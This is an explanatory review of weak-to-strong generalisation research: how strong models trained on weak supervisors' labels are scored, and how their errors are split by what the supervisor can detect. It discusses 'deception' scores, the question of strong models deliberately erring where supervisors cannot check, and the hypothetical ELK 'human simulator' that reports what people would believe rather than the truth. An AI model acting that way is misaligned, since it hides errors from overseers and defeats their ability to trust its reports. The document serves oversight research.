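# Measuring a strong model's errors by what its weak supervisor knows

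## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable model's answers and ends up more accurate than the model that gave them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, study it as a stand-in for people supervising models whose work they can't reliably judge, a problem the researchers expect to grow. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people compare outputs, then training the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its developers may have no reliable way to judge whether the code is safe to run, and it is unclear what the model learns from judgements that are often wrong.

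Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels usually report the strong model's accuracy, which doesn't show whether its errors are on questions the weaker model understands. The weaker model could catch a wrong answer to a question it understands, but it will miss one when the question is beyond it. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to count these two kinds of error separately, building on an experimental design from 2023.

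### Three training runs

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the future system, and trained three models.

The researchers made the supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on one task. The supervisor then answered questions that were not in its training data, and its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. The researchers produced the student by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on only the weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. This ceiling model represents what the large model can do on the task when its labels are correct. Researchers can build a ceiling model only for tasks whose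 answers they already have, so they could not build one for a task that people cannot judge.

From the three accuracies Burns and colleagues computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is 20 points, and the student has closed 10 of them, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 100%.

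The 2023 results varied a good deal by task. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, recovering roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this one is also the closest to how developers train assistants.

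Later work has reported higher figures, at least on small models. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When one of the agents' methods was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

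*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) adds newer evidence on human preferences. It compares students trained on weak labels with strong models trained on correct labels, and tests both on subjects outside their training data. The change of subject lowered accuracy by 5.22 percentage points even with correct labels, while weak labels lowered a plainly trained student's accuracy by only another 1.15 points. These figures are points of accuracy, not shares of a gap, so they can't be compared directly with the 10% from 2023, but they suggest that weak labels need not be the main cause of lost accuracy. Both the newer and older comparisons still rely on overall accuracy.

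### Preference pairs, reward models and preference optimisation

Most of the experiments that locate a student's errors use preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. A weak supervisor may mark the worse response as better.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that gives each response a single number, its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting one. The method assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one unit gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model so that the response labelled "better" has a high probability of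 being preferred. In the standard pipeline, developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, at the best solution to the reinforcement-learning problem, the reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π_ref is the probability that a fixed starting model gives it, and β is a constant. Substituting this expression into the formula above makes it possible to train the language model directly on the pairs.

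*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also removed the fixed starting model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word) times a constant, and the better response has to score higher by a set margin. Averaging stops long responses from losing just because they contain more tokens. After DPO training, the better response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the pairs DPO had trained on, so which response a model "prefers" can depend on the quantity used to measure preference.

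The methods also differ in what the student receives. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of label. In its reward-model experiments, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities, which showed how sure the supervisor was (0.55 versus 0.95, for example). In its DPO and SimPO experiments, the student received only the order of the two responses. In both cases, the researchers could score any trained model's confidence from 0 to 1 by how strongly it preferred the correct response in a pair. A score below 0.5 means the model preferred the wrong response.

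### Two students with the same accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right half the time can fail on entirely different questions. An example with 100 preference pairs shows why this matters for supervision, using the earlier accuracies of 60% for the supervisor and 80% for the ceiling model. For now, "knows" means "gets right", though published scores mostly use a stricter test based on confidence, and the ceiling model stands in for what the student could know.

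Crossing the two divisions gives four cells. The counts below are invented. Students A and B each make 30 errors, so both score 70% and have a PGR of 50%.

| | Supervisor-known | Supervisor-unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Student-known** | 55 pairs: A errs on 15, B on 2 | 25 pairs: A errs on 2, B on 15 |
| **Student-unknown** | 5 pairs: A errs on 3, B on 3 | 15 pairs: A errs on 10, B on 10 |

The students differ only in the top row, where B has 13 fewer errors than A in the left column and 13 more in the right. Someone who could check the students' answers only against the supervisor's would catch 18 of A's errors and 5 of B's.

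The comparison would mislead them further. Each pair has two possible answers, so student and supervisor agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. A agrees with the supervisor on 54 pairs and B on 80. B looks much better by this measure, but a good part of its agreement consists of shared mistakes.

The supervisor's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to what a student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, when error is measured as squared error, a linear student inherits only the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The theorem does not cover fine-tuned language models, which are not linear, but there is no obvious reason to expect the supervisor's accuracy to be a better guide for them.

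### Why the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell matters most

Yang and colleagues introduced the four cells to study a student with two conflicting goals. The student learned from weak labels to prefer harmless responses while also training on a second goal, such as helpfulness. Some loss of harmlessness is expected. The researchers asked which cells the loss falls in, and proposed an order in which a supervisor should want it to fall.

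If the student must lose accuracy, it should lose it first on pairs that neither model knows, since neither had a firm answer to begin with. Next are pairs that only the supervisor knows, where the student was already weak and the supervisor can detect the errors. Pairs that both know come third, because the student was able to answer them, but the supervisor can still detect and correct the errors. The student should lose accuracy last on pairs that only it knows. Difficulty doesn't explain errors on these pairs, and the supervisor can't detect them. These pairs are also the main reason to use a stronger model, since there is little gain if the student is reliable only where its supervisor could have answered.

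One of Yang and colleagues' test pairs is an example of such an input. The prompt asks for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists methods, and the other declines and suggests help with energy bills. GPT-2, trained on correct labels, gave the harmless response a confidence score of 0.43, just under the 0.5 needed to choose it. Mistral-7B, a much stronger model, gave it 0.99 when trained the same way. If a Mistral student trained on that GPT-2 model's labels gets this pair wrong, its answer will match GPT-2's, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

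The order describes what a supervisor would want, not what training will produce, so a departure from it is not suspicious in itself. Students make errors in this cell even without a second goal. Goel and colleagues trained students from 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model (the student's base model trained on good labels) got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time on average. They missed more than a quarter of these questions, though the weak labels were their only disadvantage.

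In the same data, the students still scored 42.2% on questions where only the supervisor was right, which is a reason not to take "student-unknown" too literally. Goel and colleagues credit this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, although a fair number of correct answers on two-choice questions could be luck.

### Copying the supervisor

Concern about errors of this kind predates the experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers also train it to answer questions about the room, using cases in which people are sure of the answer. The system could do well in that training either as a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out about the room, or as a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the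 video. Both give identical answers on cases that people judge correctly, so the training data from those cases can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when somebody has tampered with the camera and the video looks fine. If people have made mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better.

When the supervisor is a small model, the equivalent is a student that reproduces every weak label. In the table above, this student would have a PGR of 0 and make 40 errors, 25 of them in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell.

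Burns and colleagues found that their students copied some of the supervisor's errors, since they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on preference data often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, but this is only weak reassurance. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, whereas their students had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Copying could therefore be easier when the supervisor is a person.

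### The word "deception"

The best-known measures of these errors have "deception" in their names, but they count errors and do not measure intent. Yang and colleagues' deception score is the share of goal-conflict errors that fall in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) defines blind-spot deception as the share of a student's errors that it makes confidently while the supervisor is close to undecided. Yang and colleagues ask whether strong models "might deliberately make mistakes", but counting errors cannot answer that question. The student that copies every weak label has 25 of its 40 errors in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell, although it has only fit the labels it was given.

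## Deciding which inputs the supervisor knows

The example of students A and B used the simplest test of knowledge, in which a supervisor knows an input if it answers correctly. Researchers have also used tests based on how confident the supervisor is in the correct answer, how close it is to undecided, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The choice of test affects every later count, because an error belongs in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell only if the input fails the test the researchers chose.

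### Correctness

Burns and colleagues split inputs by whether the supervisor answered them correctly, then measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor in each group. Their language tasks all have two possible answers, so agreement equals the student's accuracy where the supervisor is right and its error rate where the supervisor is wrong.

Student A agrees with the supervisor on 42 of the 60 pairs that the supervisor gets right and on 12 of the 40 that it gets wrong. Student B agrees on 55 of the 60 and 25 of the 40, so it repeats more than twice as many of the supervisor's mistakes as A does.

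The finding that larger students copy fewer errors comes from this split. The trend was strongest on the inputs the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when Burns and colleagues used a measure that includes the student's probabilities as well as its final answers. The result is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. They suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least when there is little fine-tuning data.

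They also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradict the weak labels. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings it fell below the student's accuracy. On two-answer tasks, this can happen only if the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes, as student A does, with 54% agreement and 70% accuracy, but student B does not.

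Correctness is a flawed test of what the supervisor knows because lucky guesses count as knowledge. A supervisor that knew 20 answers out of 100 and tossed a coin for the rest would get about 60 right, 40 of them by luck. Retraining the supervisor with a different random seed could move many of those lucky answers into the group counted as unknown.

### Confidence in the correct answer

Yang and colleagues use a stricter criterion. In their main experiments, an input is supervisor-known only if the supervisor's confidence score for the correct response is at least T = 0.75. Every other input is supervisor-unknown, including one the supervisor gets right with a score of 0.55.

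The rule treats every input with a score below 0.75 as unknown, so the unknown group mixes inputs where the supervisor is unsure with inputs where it is confidently wrong. For example, the group includes both inputs scored at 0.55, where the supervisor slightly favors the correct response, and inputs scored at 0.05, where it strongly favors the wrong one.

The difference matters for explaining a student's error. In the reward-model experiments, the student trains on the supervisor's scores. A training pair with a score of 0.55 teaches the student almost no preference between the two responses, while a pair with a score of 0.05 teaches it to prefer the wrong one with near certainty. If the student later fails on test pairs like the second, it may have learned the error from its labels. That explanation is less plausible for test pairs like the first, because those labels slightly favored the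 correct response.

The supervisor's score also affects whether the error can be caught. At 0.55, the supervisor's own answer is correct, so comparing the two models' answers would reveal the student's mistake, but at 0.05 the comparison would reveal nothing. Yet the threshold puts both mistakes in the cell meant for errors the supervisor can't detect.

### A band around 0.5

Osooli and colleagues treat the supervisor as uncertain when its score is within a distance τ of 0.5. Their main results use τ = 0.25, so scores from 0.25 to 0.75 count as uncertain. For example, a score of 0.55 counts as uncertain but a score of 0.05 does not.

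With these settings, the threshold rule's unknown group consists of the band plus all scores of 0.25 or less. Researchers could therefore report confidently right, hesitant and confidently wrong as three separate groups without extra measurements. This seems better than either two-way division, since a reader could still merge the groups.

Another advantage of the band is that checking whether an input falls inside it doesn't require the correct label. If nobody knows which response in a pair is correct, nobody knows whether the supervisor's score for the correct one is 0.40 or 0.60, but both are 0.1 away from 0.5. However, when an input falls outside the band, the test shows only that the supervisor is confident and can't tell whether the supervisor is right.

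### Consistency across repeated answers

The first three tests are easiest to apply when there are two fixed responses to compare. For open-ended mathematics questions, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a supervisor such as Llama 3 8B answer each question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. They used the most common final answer as the weak label and its share of the ten answers as the confidence. They then trained a larger model, such as Llama 3 70B, only on questions where this share reached a chosen threshold.

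The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the filter raised the Llama models' PGR from 7% to 99%. Accuracy rose less, from 75.2% to 80.3%, because only 5.6 points separated the supervisor from the ceiling model.

Stricter filters removed more of the hard questions. Average difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten answers had to match. Questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% of the training set to 4.3%. Beyond a certain threshold, the students got worse even though their labels were still improving.

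Shi and colleagues then gave the discarded questions to the newly trained student. They sampled its answers repeatedly, kept the consistent ones, and used these together with the first set to train the large model afresh. On GSM8K this added between 0.7 and 1.9 points of accuracy, depending on the first threshold. When they added the student's answers without filtering them for consistency, accuracy fell or stayed the same. The discarded questions seem to have included a fair number that the stronger model could answer, so the procedure identified, without an answer key, roughly the questions that the student knew and the supervisor didn't.

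Consistency can also mean agreement among several supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) called an input easy if all of its weak models gave the same answer. These models typically shared one architecture and were trained from different random seeds. The student trained first on only the easy inputs. After that, training also adjusted how much weight each weak model's labels received, and the most accurate weak model usually ended up with the most weight. The method is meant for data unlike the supervisors' training data, where ordinary weak-to-strong training can leave the student worse than its supervisor, as it did on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

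Both versions of the test detect inconsistent answers. If a supervisor gets a certain type of problem wrong in the same way every time, its ten answers will match and the test will miss the error.

### Six inputs under the four tests

The table applies the tests to six invented preference pairs. The third column shows how many times out of ten the supervisor picks the correct response when asked which is better. This count may not correlate with the confidence score, which is calculated from the probabilities of the two texts, not from the supervisor's answers. An input passes the consistency test if at least eight of the ten verdicts match.

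| Pair | Confidence score | Correct verdicts out of 10 | Correctness | Threshold of 0.75 | Band from 0.25 to 0.75 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | known | known | known | known |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6 | known | known | known | unknown |
| 3 | 0.60 | 9 | known | unknown | unknown | known |
| 4 | 0.55 | 6 | known | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
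| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | unknown | unknown | known | known |

Only pair 1 is known under every test, and only pair 5 is unknown under every test. The other four move.

Suppose a student could have answered all six pairs correctly but gets pairs 4 and 6 wrong. Under the threshold, both errors are on supervisor-unknown inputs, so the share is 100%. Under each of the other three tests, the share is 50%. The error counted is pair 6 under correctness, where the supervisor is confidently wrong, and pair 4 under the band and the consistency test, where the supervisor is unsure. Two studies using different tests could therefore report the same share for different kinds of error.

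Pair 6 is also the reason to be careful with the word "known" in the last two columns. The supervisor is as firm and consistent on pair 6 as on pair 1, so a test based only on its firmness or consistency cannot distinguish the two pairs.

### What the confidence score measures

For language models trained with SimPO, Yang and colleagues compute the confidence score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each response. Osooli and colleagues use the same formula. For a response of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average log-probability is

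ℓ = (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

and the score is

confidence score = σ(ℓ of the correct response − ℓ of the wrong response)

The exponential of ℓ is the geometric mean of the response's per-token probabilities. If this mean is g₁ for the correct response and g₂ for the wrong one, the score is g₁ ÷ (g₁ + g₂). The score reaches 0.75 when g₁ is three times g₂, for example 0.45 against 0.15. This corresponds to a gap in ℓ of ln 3, or about 1.10.

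That standard is hard for a long text to meet, because small differences per token add up. If two responses of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 per token in log-probability, the total difference is 10, so the model assigns one response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of the other, but the score is only 0.525.

The next table shows this case and two larger gaps, all for 100-token responses. The fourth column uses the full SimPO formula from training, in which Yang and colleagues multiply the gap by 2 and subtract a margin of 1 before applying σ. The last column uses their score for DPO-trained models, which is the sum of the log-probabilities divided by a constant of 50 instead of by the length.

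| Gap per token | Confidence score | How many times likelier the correct response is | Probability in SimPO training | Score in the DPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 22,000 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.77 | 0.90 |

At a gap of 0.5, the model separates the two responses by exactly SimPO's margin, yet the score of 0.62 still places the pair in the unknown group. The DPO version gives higher scores for the same probabilities at this length, but it also favours shorter responses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this length bias and point out that changing the constant is equivalent to changing the threshold. With 25 in place of 50, for example, a threshold of 0.75 would admit the same pairs as a threshold of 0.63 does now.

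The score is not the probability that the model is right. Nothing in the formula ensures that the model is right on three quarters of the pairs where its preferred response scores 0.75. The score also depends on wording, so a refusal made of stock phrases can have a high probability per token whether or not the model would judge it the better reply. In the reward-model experiments, training fits the score directly to a preference probability, but the model can still be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

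Per-token scores can be very close to 0.5 in practice. Osooli and colleagues report that their supervisors' scores on 5,000 test pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.123 to 0.129. If the average is near 0.5, the band from 0.25 to 0.75 contains at least 73% of the scores, or about 95% if the distribution is also bell-shaped. In the bell-shaped case, only 2% or 3% of the pairs would count as supervisor-known at a threshold of 0.75. Neither division would help much in identifying which inputs are difficult for these supervisors.

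### Estimating which weak labels are correct

Correctness and the 0.75 threshold both need correct labels for the inputs being sorted. Researchers have these labels in an experiment, but they can't use either test on tasks that nobody can mark. The band and the consistency test don't need labels, but they count an input as known even when the supervisor is confidently wrong about it.

Li and Cai show that, for linear students and squared error, unlabelled data can't remove this limitation. Disagreements among supervisors show how their errors differ, but an error they all share can't be detected, because their answers would be the same if the truth were shifted by that amount and they had not made the error. In one of their examples, two worlds produce identical unlabelled data, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels is worse than that supervisor in one world and better in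 the other. Without correct labels, any method for telling the two worlds apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A modest number of correct labels is enough to choose among supervisors, and that number depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is.

Another way out is to borrow correct labels from a similar task. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether a weak label is right. Its input is the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes at the final token of its answer. The method has four steps:

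1. The supervisor answers questions from a labelled source dataset, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. The small network learns to predict these marks from the hidden states.
3. The supervisor answers questions from an unlabelled target dataset, and the network gives each answer a trust score from 0 to 1.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest trust scores.

In the multiple-choice experiments, the source was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the targets were five other question sets. With the half-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, the average AUC was 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label receives a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the labels the researchers kept, 98% were correct. The AUC varied widely between question sets, with 1.00 on elementary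 science and 0.76 on social situations. On a hard mathematics set, the AUC was 0.83, and only 69% of the kept labels were correct.

Students trained on the trusted labels often did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels. On multiple-choice questions, the difference was not statistically significant in five of eight comparisons, and in one the trusted labels were better. Chess results were less even. The largest Qwen student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with correct ones, while the largest OLMo2 student scored 41.5% and 54.5%.

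Uzunoğlu and colleagues also selected training labels by the supervisor's average log-probability per token, which the confidence score is based on. This helps check whether that average tracks what the supervisor knows. The table gives the accuracy of two students under each selection method.

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 73.8% | 45.8% |
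| Weak labels chosen without a trust or confidence score | 74.7% | 43.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest log-probability | 75.1% | 41.3% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust score | 80.9% | 51.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 51.7% |

In both cases log-probability was a poor guide. The mathematics student did worse after training on the most "confident" labels than with no further training. These contrasts are among the clearest; for some other pairs of models the two methods were close, and for one chess student log-probability did better. Still, the supervisor's hidden states seem to contain information about its correctness that the probability of its answer does not capture. However, the test concerns the probability of an answer the supervisor chose, whereas the confidence score compares two responses that someone else wrote.

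Some inputs that the supervisor appears to fail may be ones where the answer key is wrong. In the chess results, just under 5% of the moves that the trust function kept did not match the dataset's solution. When the researchers replaced these with the official moves, all four students they tested scored slightly lower. A chess engine rated many of the supervisor's "wrong" moves as stronger than the official ones. Unreliable answer keys are probably a bigger problem for preference data, where people often disagree about which response is better.

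Trust functions were built to filter training data, and dividing test inputs into known and unknown is harder. A filter can discard correct labels as long as the ones it keeps are reliable. In a division, every correct label that the network rejects puts an input the supervisor answered correctly into the unknown group. The share of kept labels that are correct does not measure how often this happens. Like the consistency filter, the network also tends to keep easy inputs. The chess puzzles it kept had lower difficulty ratings than the full set.

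The method still needs correct labels. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the target dataset's correct answers to decide how many weak labels to keep, though not which ones. They suggest using a small labelled sample from the target task instead in practice. Training the network also requires labels. On chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

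The labelled source also has to resemble the target. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A trust function can therefore help with new questions in a familiar format, but there is little reason to rely on it for a kind of task that nobody has been able to label. It also needs the supervisor's hidden states, which a human supervisor can't provide.

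## Deciding which inputs the student knows

A student's error on an input the supervisor doesn't know may only mean that the input was too hard for both models. To count the error as one the student could have avoided, researchers need evidence that the student knows the answer. The student's wrong answer can't provide this evidence, so they have to test another version of the same model.

### The ceiling model as a test

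Researchers usually use the ceiling model to decide which inputs the student knows. Yang and colleagues count a test pair as student-known if the ceiling model's confidence score is at least 0.75, the same threshold they use for the supervisor.

They chose to test the ceiling model because it learned from the same 4,000 correctly labelled pairs as the supervisor, so a difference between their scores reflects the models and not the labels. They could have tested the reference student instead, but it learned from the same weak labels as the student they were judging. A low score would then be harder to interpret, because the supervisor's mistakes could have caused it.

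The choice of model changes how the pair about stealing electricity is classified. The Mistral-7B ceiling model gave the harmless response a score of 0.99, while the reference student, trained on GPT-2's labels, gave it only 0.53. The pair therefore counts as student-known only when the ceiling model is used. A student that also trained on helpfulness gave the harmless response 0.30, which is an error. This error falls in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell only because Yang and colleagues used the ceiling model to decide what the student knows.

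The score of 0.99 shows that Mistral-7B can make this judgement after training on 4,000 correct labels. It is less clear whether the model could already make it before training, or whether 4,000 labels from GPT-2 would have been enough.

### Whether training reveals knowledge or adds it

The ceiling model can't have memorised the answers to the test pairs, because those pairs were not in its training data. However, training on correct labels may have taught it a general rule that the base model did not have.

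*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme case. The researchers built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labelled that one as better. They asked pretrained models only which poem was better, so the models could not have known about this preference. A ceiling model trained on the labels would probably learn the rule and score close to 1 on new pairs. If a weak supervisor had missed the rule, its student would get many of these pairs wrong, and the split would count them as pairs the student knew. Harmlessness labels are less arbitrary, but they also depend partly on conventions that a model may have to learn from the labels.

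*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that an increase in accuracy doesn't show whether training drew out knowledge a model already had or taught it something new. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the strong models averaged 75.1% accuracy when the researchers trained only a classifier on top of them, and 86.3% as ceiling models. The 11.2-point difference could come from existing knowledge, new learning, or both.

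The speed of learning gives more information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on the model's loss on each training label just before it trains on that label. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the label, so a probability of 0.5 costs one bit. For n labels with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the excess description length, or EDL, is

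EDL = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − n × (the final model's average loss on test data)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 two-choice labels. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per label and finish with 0.2 bits on test data. One model stays at 1 bit for 20 labels and then drops to 0.2, so its losses add up to 216 bits and its EDL is 16 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 labels, with an average loss of about 0.6 bits, so its EDL is about 400 bits. One would expect the first pattern if the model already had the ability and needed only a few examples to identify the task. The second looks more like learning something new.

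EDL is limited as a test of prior knowledge, mainly because it describes a whole training run and can't show which test pairs the base model knew. One informative example can also rule out many possible rules, so a model could learn the preference for sun poems with a very low EDL even though the labels supplied the decisive information. Learning the expected answer format can distort the early losses too, which is why Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

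*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked how a language model learned the identifier codes of individual medical terms during fine-tuning. The model learned codes more accurately if it had some knowledge of them beforehand, and the ones it knew best came first, mostly between the fourth and eighth pass through the data. A single fine-tuning run can therefore bring out some facts and teach others. These facts were in the training data, whereas researchers test a ceiling model on new inputs, but they could similarly record the ceiling model's score for each test pair several times during training. Pairs that reach 0.75 early would be better candidates for prior knowledge than pairs that reach it only at the end.

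### Answers the ceiling model misses

The ceiling model can also understate what a student is able to learn. The evidence comes from the 180 training runs of Goel and colleagues, one for each of 12 model pairs on each of 15 datasets. The four supervisors had one to three billion parameters, and the three strong models had seven to nine billion.

For each dataset, the researchers randomly split the training questions in half. They trained the supervisor and the ceiling model on one half with correct labels, and the student on the other half with weak labels. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model had trained on the student's half, so the researchers could compare all three models on those questions as well as on the test questions.

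They sorted the questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly, and measured the student's accuracy in each group. The shares in the second column follow from the average test accuracies: 79.2% for the supervisor, 86.3% for the ceiling model, and 89.2% for at least one of the two being right.

| Which model is right | Share of test questions | Student's accuracy on test data | Student's accuracy on training data |
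|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% | 9% |

On the training data, the students did slightly better on average on questions that only the supervisor got right than on those that only the ceiling model got right. This held for all four pairs with Gemma 2 9B as the student, but for only one of the other eight. On the test data, the student in every pair did better on questions that only the ceiling model got right. Training on a supervisor's answers thus affects the student most on the questions it trained on, while on new questions the student behaves more like its own ceiling model.

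Students could have gotten some of the correct answers in the "only the supervisor" row by copying the supervisor. Each question has two possible answers, so when the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student must agree with one of them. On these disputed questions in the test set, students agreed with the supervisor 42% of the time when the supervisor was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. On the training data, the figures were 59% and 44%. A student that copied regardless of the question would agree with the supervisor equally often in both cases. The gaps of 14 and 15 points suggest that the students also learned something useful from their supervisors.

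Chance may account for part of this gap. When Goel and colleagues retrained models on the other half of the data, still with correct labels, 10% to 11% of the predictions changed. They use this to explain why students got 12% of the test questions right when both other models were wrong. Chance changes are probably more common on disputed questions, where predictions seem less stable. A fairer comparison would use a second ceiling model, trained on correct labels for the student's half of the data. If it also got about 42% of the "only the supervisor" questions right, there would be little reason to credit the supervisor.

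Two other choices affect how far the result generalises. The researchers used the training objective that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers. This tends to reduce copying, so students might copy more under ordinary training. The researchers also dropped three smaller supervisors after training on those supervisors' labels made students worse on some tasks. Students would have less to learn from a poor supervisor.

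Even so, "student-unknown" is better understood as "not known after this particular training", because the same base model can answer some questions as a student that it misses as a ceiling model. This also makes the ceiling model a questionable upper limit for the PGR. The students' PGR, calculated from the average accuracies, is about 46%, but it falls to 33% if the upper limit is the 89.2% that the supervisor and ceiling model reach together.

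The more serious problem for the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell is that predictions change with retraining. The questions that only the ceiling model answered correctly make up about 10% of the test set, and retraining changed a similar share of all predictions. Many questions could therefore enter or leave the cell depending on which half of the data the researchers used. A threshold of 0.75 should exclude some lucky answers, but scores near the threshold can change too. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so their results can't show how much the cell would change.

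### Prompting and repeated sampling

Researchers can test the strong model without fine-tuning it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt before each question. This needs far fewer correct labels than a ceiling model does, and a few examples are likely to teach the model less than fine-tuning would. But they might still be enough to reveal the preference for sun poems. The model may also know an answer but not give it in response to the prompt, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it doesn't know.

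If the examples in a prompt come from a weak supervisor, the test may miss knowledge that the student has and the supervisor lacks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five people labelled 48 examples for a task on which pretrained models were much better than humans. The labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% were correct, and prompting with them failed to bring out the models' full ability.

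Asking the same question several times gives a finer measure than asking it once. On a two-choice question, a model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right once, but only about a 0.1% chance of being right ten times in a row if its guesses are independent. A model that always favours the first option might give the same answer every time, so researchers should also vary the order of the options. Ten answers also take roughly ten times as much compute to generate as one.

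Counting correct answers requires an answer key. Without one, researchers can measure only consistency, which has the same weakness for students as for supervisors.

### A classifier for questions the student can answer

Another approach is to train the strong model to predict whether it will answer correctly. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". They used it to decide when a student should learn from its supervisor and when it should rely on its own answers:

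1. The strong model answers questions from a labelled dataset, with four examples in the prompt to show the answer format.
2. The researchers mark each question "IK" if the answer is correct and "IDK" ("I don't know") if it is wrong.
3. They fine-tune the strong model, with an added classification layer, to predict these marks.
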